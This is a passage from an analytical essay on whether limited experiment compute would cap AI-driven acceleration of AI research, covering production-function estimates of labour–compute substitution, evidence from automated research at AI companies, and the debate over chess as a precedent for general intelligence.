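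Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small model that he had already tuned by hand. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran about 700 trials and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, it trained about 11 percent faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the larger model had 24 layers instead of 12, and its time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

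On average, each of the 20 changes made training only about 0.6 percent faster. As in Stockfish, the total improvement came from many small gains found among a much larger number of failures. With 700 attempts, some useless changes are likely to pass by luck, so testing on the larger model served the same purpose as the second stage of testing on Fishtest. But that test combined all 20 changes, so it could not show which had helped.

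Improvements are more likely to carry over because the larger model belongs to the same family as the smaller one. Karpathy's nanochat project, which trains these models, accepts new records only if the changes are "principled enough to generalize across model depths". Karpathy expects leading laboratories to have many agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". That would reduce human work, but the laboratories would still need compute for the larger tests.

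Some critics told Kahn's readers that nothing new had happened, since companies had long automated such searches. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier trials. Prime Intellect, a company, let agents compete in a version of the GPT-2 speed contest. It found that they were very good at tuning and combining known methods, but that they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed the records set by people to keep improving.

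### When small results carry over

Small trials are most reliable for comparing designs trained on the same data, when the difference shows in small models and researchers have tuned both designs well. Testing at several sizes also shows whether the advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger. A trial at one size would not have shown that Muon's advantage changes with model size. But small trials, even at several sizes, can't reveal problems that first appear when a model no longer fits on one chip, or when a run lasts long enough for the weights to grow too large.

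Small models lack some abilities entirely. On a test with four possible answers to each question, a model that can only guess scores about 25 percent. A slightly better model that still has to guess scores about the same, so the test can't distinguish them. Porian and colleagues note that models at the scales they studied can't do most tasks from instructions or a few examples, and that predicting these abilities from small models remains an open problem.

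Models trained on the same text tend to have similar abilities when their error is the same, so a researcher can choose the design that reaches a low error with the least computing without knowing which abilities will result. The researcher can't use this method to predict when a model will be able to prove a theorem or run a company. It also doesn't help with training that rewards correct solutions, because a model that never finds one has nothing to learn from.

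What researchers know about the link between prediction error and ability comes from experience with language models, which all learn to predict text. A new kind of learning algorithm might not predict text, and its inventor would have no record of what a result on a toy problem means for a larger system. The inventor would then need a theory of why the algorithm should keep improving, or toy problems that already require the abilities in question. This makes it harder for researchers to find the core of intelligence by playing with toy models, as Byrnes expects they will.

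## Whether more thought can replace experiments, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who are short of compute can put more thought into each experiment. They can work out beforehand which ideas are likely to fail, test the rest at a smaller scale, and stop a bad run after an hour instead of a week. If this works well enough, a small group could keep up with a company that has thousands of times as many chips.

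AI systems that do research have made this question more pressing, because a company may soon have the equivalent of a million extra researchers but only the chips it already owns. Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms produce better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Others expect the AI researchers to spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

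### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. The usual one in this debate is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour (from people or AI systems) and Y is research output, meaning the speed at which algorithms improve. All three equal 1 at today's level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, says how much compute matters relative to labour at that starting point.

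The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ percent more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits research.

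If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7, the two have equal weights and the amount of compute is fixed, even an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress only about fivefold. At that elasticity, ρ is about −0.43. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labour grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^2.33, or about 5.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
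|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

The limit also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.7, it falls from 5 to 2.6 if the weight is two thirds and rises to 13 if the weight is one third.

The same figures apply to a small group, because scaling both inputs in this formula scales the output by the same factor. A group with as much research labour as a large company but a thousandth of its experiment compute would produce about 0.5 percent as much research at an elasticity of 0.7, about 3 percent at an elasticity of 1, and about a third at 2.58. But the formula describes the average speed of progress from many improvements, so it can't predict whether a few people will find one exceptional idea, as the inventors of the Transformer did with eight chips.

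### An elasticity borrowed from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a lack of compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes their argument and gives Tom Davidson's reply. Epoch's researchers knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, the explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

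The formula's limit of 5 applies to the speed of progress, not its total amount, so algorithms could still improve a thousandfold at five times today's speed. Epoch's conclusion also requires that ideas become harder to find, so that progress slows again after reaching the limit.

Davidson doubts that figures from factories are very informative about AI research. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise it by a factor of many thousands. Within that narrow range, the elasticity has little effect on output. Doubling the labour raises output by 38 percent at an elasticity of 0.7 and by 41 percent at 1, and real data are seldom precise enough to tell these apart.

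Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. A factory may take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Factory estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of having better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times, but the sample was small and none of them had seen such a company. Better researchers may need less compute, because they choose more informative experiments.

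Davidson also mentions an extreme case in which AI systems doing research calculate the result of an experiment by reasoning alone, so that thought fully replaces compute. He accepts that this is impractical. It would not save compute either, since these systems run on chips, and simulating a neural network by reasoning would take far more operations than running it.

Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible, and even one below 30 somewhat implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. For example, they could optimise every piece of code and design much better experiments. One route to better AI that avoids the compute limit would also be enough. He therefore puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that algorithms will improve training efficiency at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

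### Which experiments count

Another of Davidson's replies concerns what K should measure. Researchers need compute because it lets them run experiments. When a new algorithm halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. If efficiency A multiplies both inputs, then

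F(A·K, A·L) = A·F(K, L),

where F is the production function. Research output rises in proportion to A, whatever the elasticity. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so the limit of 5 no longer applies.

Progress then accelerates if the return to research, the ratio λ/β, is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency makes the next one come sooner. Erdil and colleagues estimated the ratio at about 0.83 for Stockfish, and at any value below 1 progress slows down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, including 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Both have wide margins of error, and the range for computer vision goes down to 0.73.

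This argument assumes that experiments on models of a fixed ability remain informative as the best models improve. Suppose researchers instead have to test each idea at 1 percent of the size of their largest training run. Better algorithms would make both the test model and the largest model more capable, but the same hardware could still run only the same number of these tests, which are called near-frontier experiments. If research needs near-frontier experiments, fixed hardware does fix K.

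Davidson again answers that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. The point about algorithmic progress is weaker if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, most of the measured progress came from the Transformer's growing advantage, because progress could then have stayed steady with fewer new discoveries.

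### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' own decisions. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company gets the most research it can for its money, the production function implies

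ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line that relates compute per employee to the relative price of labour.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope of this relationship was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

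In a second model, K is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Researchers who can extrapolate from trials a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. As long as this factor stays constant, it doesn't affect the estimated elasticity.

The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

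The same data can support both results. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and the largest training run becomes four times as large. An operation now costs half as much, but an experiment at 1 percent of full size costs twice as much. Suppose the company also starts spending a larger share of its research budget on compute. In the first model, it has shifted spending toward an input that became cheaper, as companies do with substitutes. In the second, it is spending more on an input that became more expensive, presumably because it can't do without it.

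| Data or method | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 to 2024 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, calculating compute prices differently lowers the first elasticity to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1, and the evidence for substitution disappears. They still describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

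The second model has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, even though they wanted to measure its effect. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the fitted equation, which helps explain why the model accounts for 98 percent of the variation. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed a lot over time.

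### What the companies spend on experiments

Later figures give a much higher ratio of research to training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. That would leave up to nine times as much for experiments and other work, instead of a third as much. The news report may have counted many experimental runs as training. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would change only the constant in the equation. But if the ratio rose over the decade, that would mean the companies were running more and more near-frontier experiments, and the second estimate would be unreliable.

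In September 2026, nine economists, including Whitfill and Wu, returned to the subject in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They call the earlier findings inconclusive, and cite similar figures from Denain and Wu for Chinese companies and other figures for OLMo 3, another family of language models.

Companies' spending on experiments helps to estimate the weight a. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of total spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 percent more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounted for the other two thirds, 1 percent more compute would raise research output by about 0.67 percent, and 1 percent more labour would raise it by about 0.33 percent. High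 spending on experiments doesn't prove that thought can't replace them, however, because companies may be buying what is cheap.

A weight of two thirds on experiments makes an explosion on fixed hardware much harder. At an elasticity of 0.7, it gives the limit of 2.6 mentioned above. At an elasticity of 1 there is no limit, but only a third of any growth in labour carries through to output. If better algorithms add AI researchers but not experiments, the return to research then has to exceed 3, instead of 1, for an explosion to happen. Some of the ranges in Tadepalli's list are that high, but only at their upper ends.

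### A trial with random compute budgets

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill proposed a more direct test in 2025. Experimenters would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovered. Random assignment removes a basic problem with company data, where successful companies both hire more people and buy more chips.

Such a trial would have to vary compute budgets a great deal. If some teams got a hundredth of the usual compute with the same staff, and compute and staff had equal weights, output would fall to 10 percent of normal at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and to less than 4 percent at 0.7. Halving the compute would cut output to 71 or 69 percent, and no trial of realistic size could detect that difference. Cutting a budget to a hundredth also costs much less than multiplying it by a hundred.

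A small-scale trial would still not show whether the discoveries work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that testing this takes as much compute as a leading company's full training run, which few organisations have.

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomized trial of labour and compute among the data they would like AI companies to produce. Because the trial would be expensive, they suggested using AI agents in place of human teams. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Their guesses would have to be accurate to within about 3 percent to distinguish an elasticity of 0.7 from one of 1.

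### Forecasts with and without an experiment limit

Forecasters have no good estimate of the elasticity, so they have to assume one. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) treat experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so extra labour makes no difference in their model. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

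In one model, algorithms improve in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's spending plans imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

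Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Past trends can't confirm the assumption, because AI companies hired researchers while buying chips. When an appendix adds labour to the model, the forecast stays the same as long as labour and compute grow at the same rate.

Tadepalli's model makes the opposite assumption and leaves out experiment compute. In the model, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks (capability) and do more work per chip on those tasks (efficiency). An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

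An intelligence explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations run with different plausible inputs. The model uses an elasticity of 0.61, which measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, not how easily labour can substitute for experiments. Tadepalli calls computing power for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so the 49 percent figure applies only if experiments never run short.

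Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort rises when AI systems gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. This approach avoids having to choose an elasticity. They roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining when research effort rises by about 15 percent per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is probably too high. The best models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so productivity rose by an average of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent, per point. The recent rate could have been higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, productivity would have risen 19 percent per point over that stretch.

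They also expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little time and compute. An agent can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster, but testing a new network design may take a large training run. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to build a model, and AI cuts the first one's share to almost nothing. Total efficiency then only doubles, and further progress depends on the second process, where each experiment takes a lot of compute.

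### Evidence from automated research

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an internal score that combines many tests. After that they gained about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as many (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

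METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the speed-up, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026.

If that guess is right, AI had made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Tadepalli, drawing on Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, attributes a little under half of past growth in the time horizon to better algorithms. If the same share applies to Anthropic's score, algorithms must now be improving about 2.5 times as fast as before.

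This is hard to reconcile with a model in which experiment compute is the only input, unless Anthropic's experiment compute also began to grow much faster. With equal weights, it would also rule out an elasticity of 0.5, which allows at most a doubling. An elasticity of 0.7 is still possible, but it would mean that AI had increased Anthropic's research labour about twelvefold, compared with about sixfold at an elasticity of 1. Nobody can measure research labour well enough to tell which of these is right. AI agents may also have reduced the compute each experiment needs, which would raise both inputs.

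Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But a bottleneck might not be visible yet at the present speed. At an elasticity of 0.7, the first tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by 2.4, and the next multiplies it by only another 1.5. The slowdown would become clear only as the speed-up approached four or five times.

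The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its forecasts forward largely because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They consider this milestone reached roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. Reaching it would greatly increase research labour, but the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress would still depend on the elasticity.

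Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. The company therefore has to separate the effect of automated research from that of compute. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

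OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents speed up research at the company and where they still do poorly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks checking on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks on the code that runs finished models. Checking on a training run saves a researcher's time, but it saves compute only if the agent stops a failing run early. The agents did worst on the code for running models, where improvements would let the same chips support more AI researchers.

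Agents could also run fewer experiments by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions that people and AI systems made during AI research. Anthropic's 2025 models made better decisions than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Better choices are the most direct way for thought to replace experiments, but the comparison doesn't show how much compute they saved.

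AI labour also takes compute away from experiments. Some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, according to Udinmwen. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share was at most 1 percent at the start.

How companies divide their chips between agents and experiments may eventually reveal the elasticity. If thought is a good substitute for experiments, a company should give agents a growing share of its chips as the agents become more efficient. If the elasticity is below 1, the company should at some point move chips back to experiments, because it will have more ideas than it can test. OpenAI's hundredfold increase doesn't settle this, since the agents had only just become useful enough to take over work from people.

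## Whether chess is a fair model for general intelligence, 1997 to 2026

Estimates of how far thought can replace experiments come from companies that train neural networks in data centres. People who expect general AI to come from a very different algorithm can reasonably answer that those estimates don't apply to it, and they often cite chess as a better precedent. In its strongest form, the argument from chess has four premises and a conclusion.

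1. In 1997 it took a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion.
2. A program written later plays at the champion's level on an ordinary home computer of the mid-1990s, so the hardware was good enough and only the program was missing.
3. A small group could have found such a program with the computers of the time, by thinking and running small trials.
4. General intelligence is like chess. An algorithm exists that needs far less compute than today's AI systems, and people can find it in the same way.
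5. Therefore a small group could develop general AI without large-scale computing for experiments.

The evidence for the first two premises is good, since Hippke's experiments with Stockfish 8 point to the mid-1990s, give or take a few years. Nobody has tested the third premise, that a program which takes little computing to run also takes little computing to discover.

The step is more plausible if the small group only had to match Kasparov, not rebuild Stockfish 8. Rebel 6, one of the best programs of the mid-1990s, was about 435 rating points below Kasparov's level on a home computer of its time. A team would have needed about 15 improvements worth 30 points each to close that gap. An improvement of that size takes about 330 games to detect, so even with ten failures for every success, the team would have needed about 54,000 test games. At a minute a game, one computer could have played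 them in less than six weeks. If each improvement had been worth only two points, the same computer would have needed more than 300 years.

Some improvements to chess engines were large and others were small. Programmers thought of null-move pruning and late move reductions at a desk, and both were large gains. But engines first reached Kasparov's level on home computers around 2006, and they needed computers much faster than those of 1995 to do it. By then, programmers had had eleven more years to think and better hardware for their tests, and they still hadn't found the program that the second premise describes.

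### What chess has and the world lacks

The fourth premise depends on how closely general intelligence resembles chess. The rules of chess fit on a page and never change, so a programmer can write them into the machine. Nobody can write down the rules for treating a patient or running a company, so a general system has to learn most of what it knows. This difference is serious if the model for general AI is a handwritten program like Stockfish 8. It matters less if the model is a learning algorithm, which can be short even if the knowledge it acquires is vast.

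Exact rules also give a chess program a perfect simulator. It can compute exactly which position a sequence of twenty moves will produce. Predictions about the world contain errors, and the errors accumulate. If each step of a prediction is right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 50 steps is entirely right only about 60 percent of the time. Deep Blue relied heavily on search, which is much less useful when the simulator is unreliable. A reader of computer scientist Ed Felten's post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018) made a similar point about picking stocks and managing people. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess, because a computer can check a proof or run the code.

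A chess game also ends with a clear score. A single trial of Byrnes's test for general AI, building a billion-dollar company, could take years, and luck would still affect the result. The quicker tests that researchers use for language models may not suit a new kind of algorithm, so a small group would struggle to tell a modest improvement from chance. The group could still recognise a very large improvement without statistics, such as a toy program that learned a new language and a new trade from a few hours' experience of each.

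Trials in chess take very little computing. One 45-minute training run in the GPT-2 speed contest takes as much computing as one to eleven million Fishtest games, enough to test ten to a hundred changes to Stockfish. Chess is close to the best case for people with little computing power, yet its programmers still borrowed thousands of computers. A group trying to develop general intelligence would need even more computing power unless a few trials were enough.

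Finally, a chess program needs no outside data. AlphaZero learned from its own games, although playing them took 5,000 chips. A general system can't learn what a hospital is by playing against itself. Much of the text it needs is public, so a lack of data need not stop a small group. But every new learning algorithm has to be trained on this text before anyone knows how well it learns, so each trial takes more computing.

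Chess may also have been an unusually easy target. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes a 2018 remark by Christiano that playing chess much better than a person takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes finds this plausible because a network in the style of AlphaZero probably needs fewer than 50 million parameters to do so, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses (connections between nerve cells). People had assumed chess used all of a player's intelligence. Christiano thought science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though it was unclear how much better. The chess result gives good reason to distrust intuitions about how much computing a task needs, but it doesn't show how much science needs.

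### McCarthy's complaint

Chess might have taught researchers more about intelligence if they had studied it differently. McCarthy (1989) complained in a draft that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like "a sport and … a business". He repeated the complaint in *AI as Sport*, published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory (McCarthy, 1997). The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of artificial intelligence in 1965, and McCarthy compared what programmers had done since to breeding fruit flies for racing.

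McCarthy described three methods of human players that he thought programs would need for harder problems. People consider only the promising moves. They quickly reject a move if a similar one has just failed in a similar position, as an early Soviet program also did. And, as in Go, they divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side. Programmers had given up the first two methods because brute force won more games. McCarthy argued that on a board of 8 by 32 squares, people would play almost as well as they do in ordinary chess, but programs of the existing kind would be unable to search deeply.

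Funders encouraged the sporting side of computer chess. In the 1970s, McCarthy told a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to recognizing complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support in the dissertation.

McCarthy also predicted that a program could play at champion level with "enormously less computation than Deep Blue". To encourage this, he proposed tournaments that severely limited computing, perhaps to one second per move on a single model of personal computer.

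McCarthy was right that far less computing would be enough, but programmers achieved this differently from how he had hoped. They brought back the selection of promising moves in a safer form and tuned it by playing games. Engines still evaluate the position as a whole. Fishtest resembles the tournament McCarthy proposed, because two versions of Stockfish play each other with the same few seconds on the same computer. These limits produced a very efficient program, but its efficiency comes largely from thousands of small changes that passed a statistical test, not from a theory of how to think about chess. That a program needs little computing to run is therefore weak evidence that anyone found it by understanding the problem.

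McCarthy's complaint also gives some support to people who believe general AI can be developed through thought, without large-scale computing for experiments. If few researchers seriously tried to understand chess, we can't tell from its history how far understanding would have taken them. After AlphaZero, Kasparov was more hopeful about the game's scientific value. He noted that a phone app could now be stronger than Deep Blue, but still regarded chess as "a laboratory of cognition".

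### Felten's straight line

Chess can also serve as an argument against rapid progress. In January 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since the 1980s. They formed nearly a straight line, rising about 50 points a year, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would follow if designing better machines worked the same way, so that ever larger increases in intelligence brought only equal steps of improvement. If *I* is a machine's intelligence and its rate of growth is proportional to log *I*, then

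dI/dt = k · log I,

and after a long time *t*, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to *t* log *t*. That is barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no intelligence explosion. Felten didn't claim to know that machine design works like this. He found it very plausible, and he argued that people who predict an explosion have to show why it doesn't. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that predictions of an explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

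Readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. One can give each player a number R = 10^(Elo/400) and predict the first player's score as R₁/(R₁ + R₂), instead of using the difference between their Elo ratings. The predictions are identical, but a gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes exponential growth in R of about 33 percent a year. Felten answered in the follow-up post that Elo is the natural scale because chess federations use it, with classes of players 200 points apart. Another reader replied that only the order of the players is real, and Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

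An intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up research, which chess ratings don't measure. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues discuss for Anthropic's engineers imply that productivity rose by about 9 percent for each point on an index of AI capabilities. At that rate, a steady gain in points means exponential growth in productivity. Steadily rising test scores are therefore compatible with accelerating research, but they aren't evidence of it.

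Felten also expected chess ratings to level off for a reason that may apply only to games. Every chess position has a best move, and no player can do better than always finding it. A program that plays half its games perfectly and makes a mistake in the rest will score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, because it will draw the first half even if it loses all the others. It can therefore be at most about 200 points weaker. Felten cited research by Regan that put the perfect player at around 3600, when Stockfish was at about 3400, and predicted that progress would stop within a few years. But Stockfish made large gains in 2020 and 2026. Chess must have some ceiling, but nobody knows of a similar one for science or engineering.

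A reader also pointed out that people can copy a machine as often as they like, even after it stops improving. Felten replied that a large supply of near-perfect chess players would hardly change human life, but a large supply of competent researchers would.

### A steady record of small tricks

Christiano met a different objection in 2021, when he offered prizes for experiments on old and new chess engines. One reader suspected he had picked chess because its record was so long and regular. If people can measure steady progress on a problem for seventy years, nobody has solved it with a single discovery. A collection of such problems will therefore make progress look slower and smoother than it usually is. The reader also saw no fundamental insights in chess between alpha-beta pruning and AlphaZero, only a long series of tricks useful for nothing else.

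Christiano answered that he knew of very few cases where a single discovery had transformed a problem people already cared about. He thought machine learning had also progressed largely through small tricks. He was interested in chess partly because its measure of success had stayed the same, whereas image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks.

This objection weakens Christiano's use of chess more than it weakens Byrnes's expectations. If progress in chess was unusually steady, it could mislead Christiano about how quickly research improves software. Byrnes expects one large discovery, and if chess is untypical, the lack of such a discovery in its history is only weak evidence against him. But chess is also a poor precedent for him, because its small tricks are the kind of improvement that takes the most experiments to find.

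Go shows the limits of handwritten programs more clearly than chess does. A Go player can have up to 361 possible moves. If every position had that many, alpha-beta pruning would have to examine at least about 94 million positions to look six plies ahead, compared with 86,000 in chess. Go also has no simple way to evaluate a position, such as counting the pieces in chess. Programmers reached the level of the best human players only with trained neural networks. If general intelligence is more like Go in this respect, an experiment with a handwritten chess engine leaves out the training, which takes the most computing.

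### Yudkowsky and the home computer from 1995

The case for a general algorithm that needs little compute doesn't have to start from chess. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, published a forecast by its researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), it gave a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. Cotra estimated the compute needed by analogy with biology, for example from the size of the human brain or from all the computation in the brains of evolving animals, and then estimated when developers could afford it.

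Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, attacked this method in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of compute needed to develop general AI falls as people learn more about how to build it. With an unlimited computer and the knowledge of 1960, the quickest way might have been to repeat evolution, which would have taken about 10⁴³ operations. By 2021 people knew how to train neural networks, which needed perhaps ten billion times fewer. He expected future discoveries to keep reducing the figure and saw no reason for it to stop at the level of the brain.

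Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a machine could think with fewer operations than a brain. A nerve cell can fire about 200 times a second at most, so the brain must do many things at once. A fast processor can imitate many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some steps depend on the results of others. The brain also uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires for its computations, so Yudkowsky doubted that evolution had made the brain's much newer methods of thinking efficient. As a standard for how far progress could go, he imagined a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a 1995 home computer.

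All this concerns the program people could eventually have. The textbook is valuable because somebody else has already done the research. Byrnes quotes an earlier remark in which Yudkowsky guessed that human ingenuity might eventually produce AI on such a computer, but didn't know if getting close would take "more like a hundred years or a thousand years". Yudkowsky's argument supports a counterpart of the second premise about chess, that a program needing little computing exists. It offers little support for the third, that a few people could find it soon without many experiments.

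Carl Shulman wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that more computing power had improved AI directly but had also let researchers run more experiments and, in chess, refine their evaluation functions. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so Shulman thought computing power deserved the most attention in forecasts. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still adds to knowledge every year. She also asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing could let alpha-beta pruning match AlphaGo, or let a 1960s chatbot match GPT-3.

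Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each algorithm makes good use of extra compute only up to some limit, and that a new algorithm mainly raises the limit, so old and new methods perform about equally on small computers. This fits the evidence from chess and language models fairly well. If Xu is right, researchers on small computers will often find it hard to see which method is better. Kosoy doubted that one smooth curve would connect performance and compute across completely different algorithms, and a new kind of algorithm could break the pattern.

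### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes makes the more direct case for a small group. In his 2023 essay, he gave 75 percent odds that a single gaming computer on sale that January could run an AI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He estimated that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals through its synapses each second, counted one operation for each, and concluded that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough. A top gaming card can run at about that speed. He also estimated that the brain stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or about 12 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory.

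An efficient program might need far fewer operations, because it only has to do the brain's job, not imitate its cells. Byrnes compares this to imitating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate it perfectly, but imitations good enough for players had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that doing the brain's job might take 100 times fewer operations than imitating its cells, though he says he gives no justification for this number.

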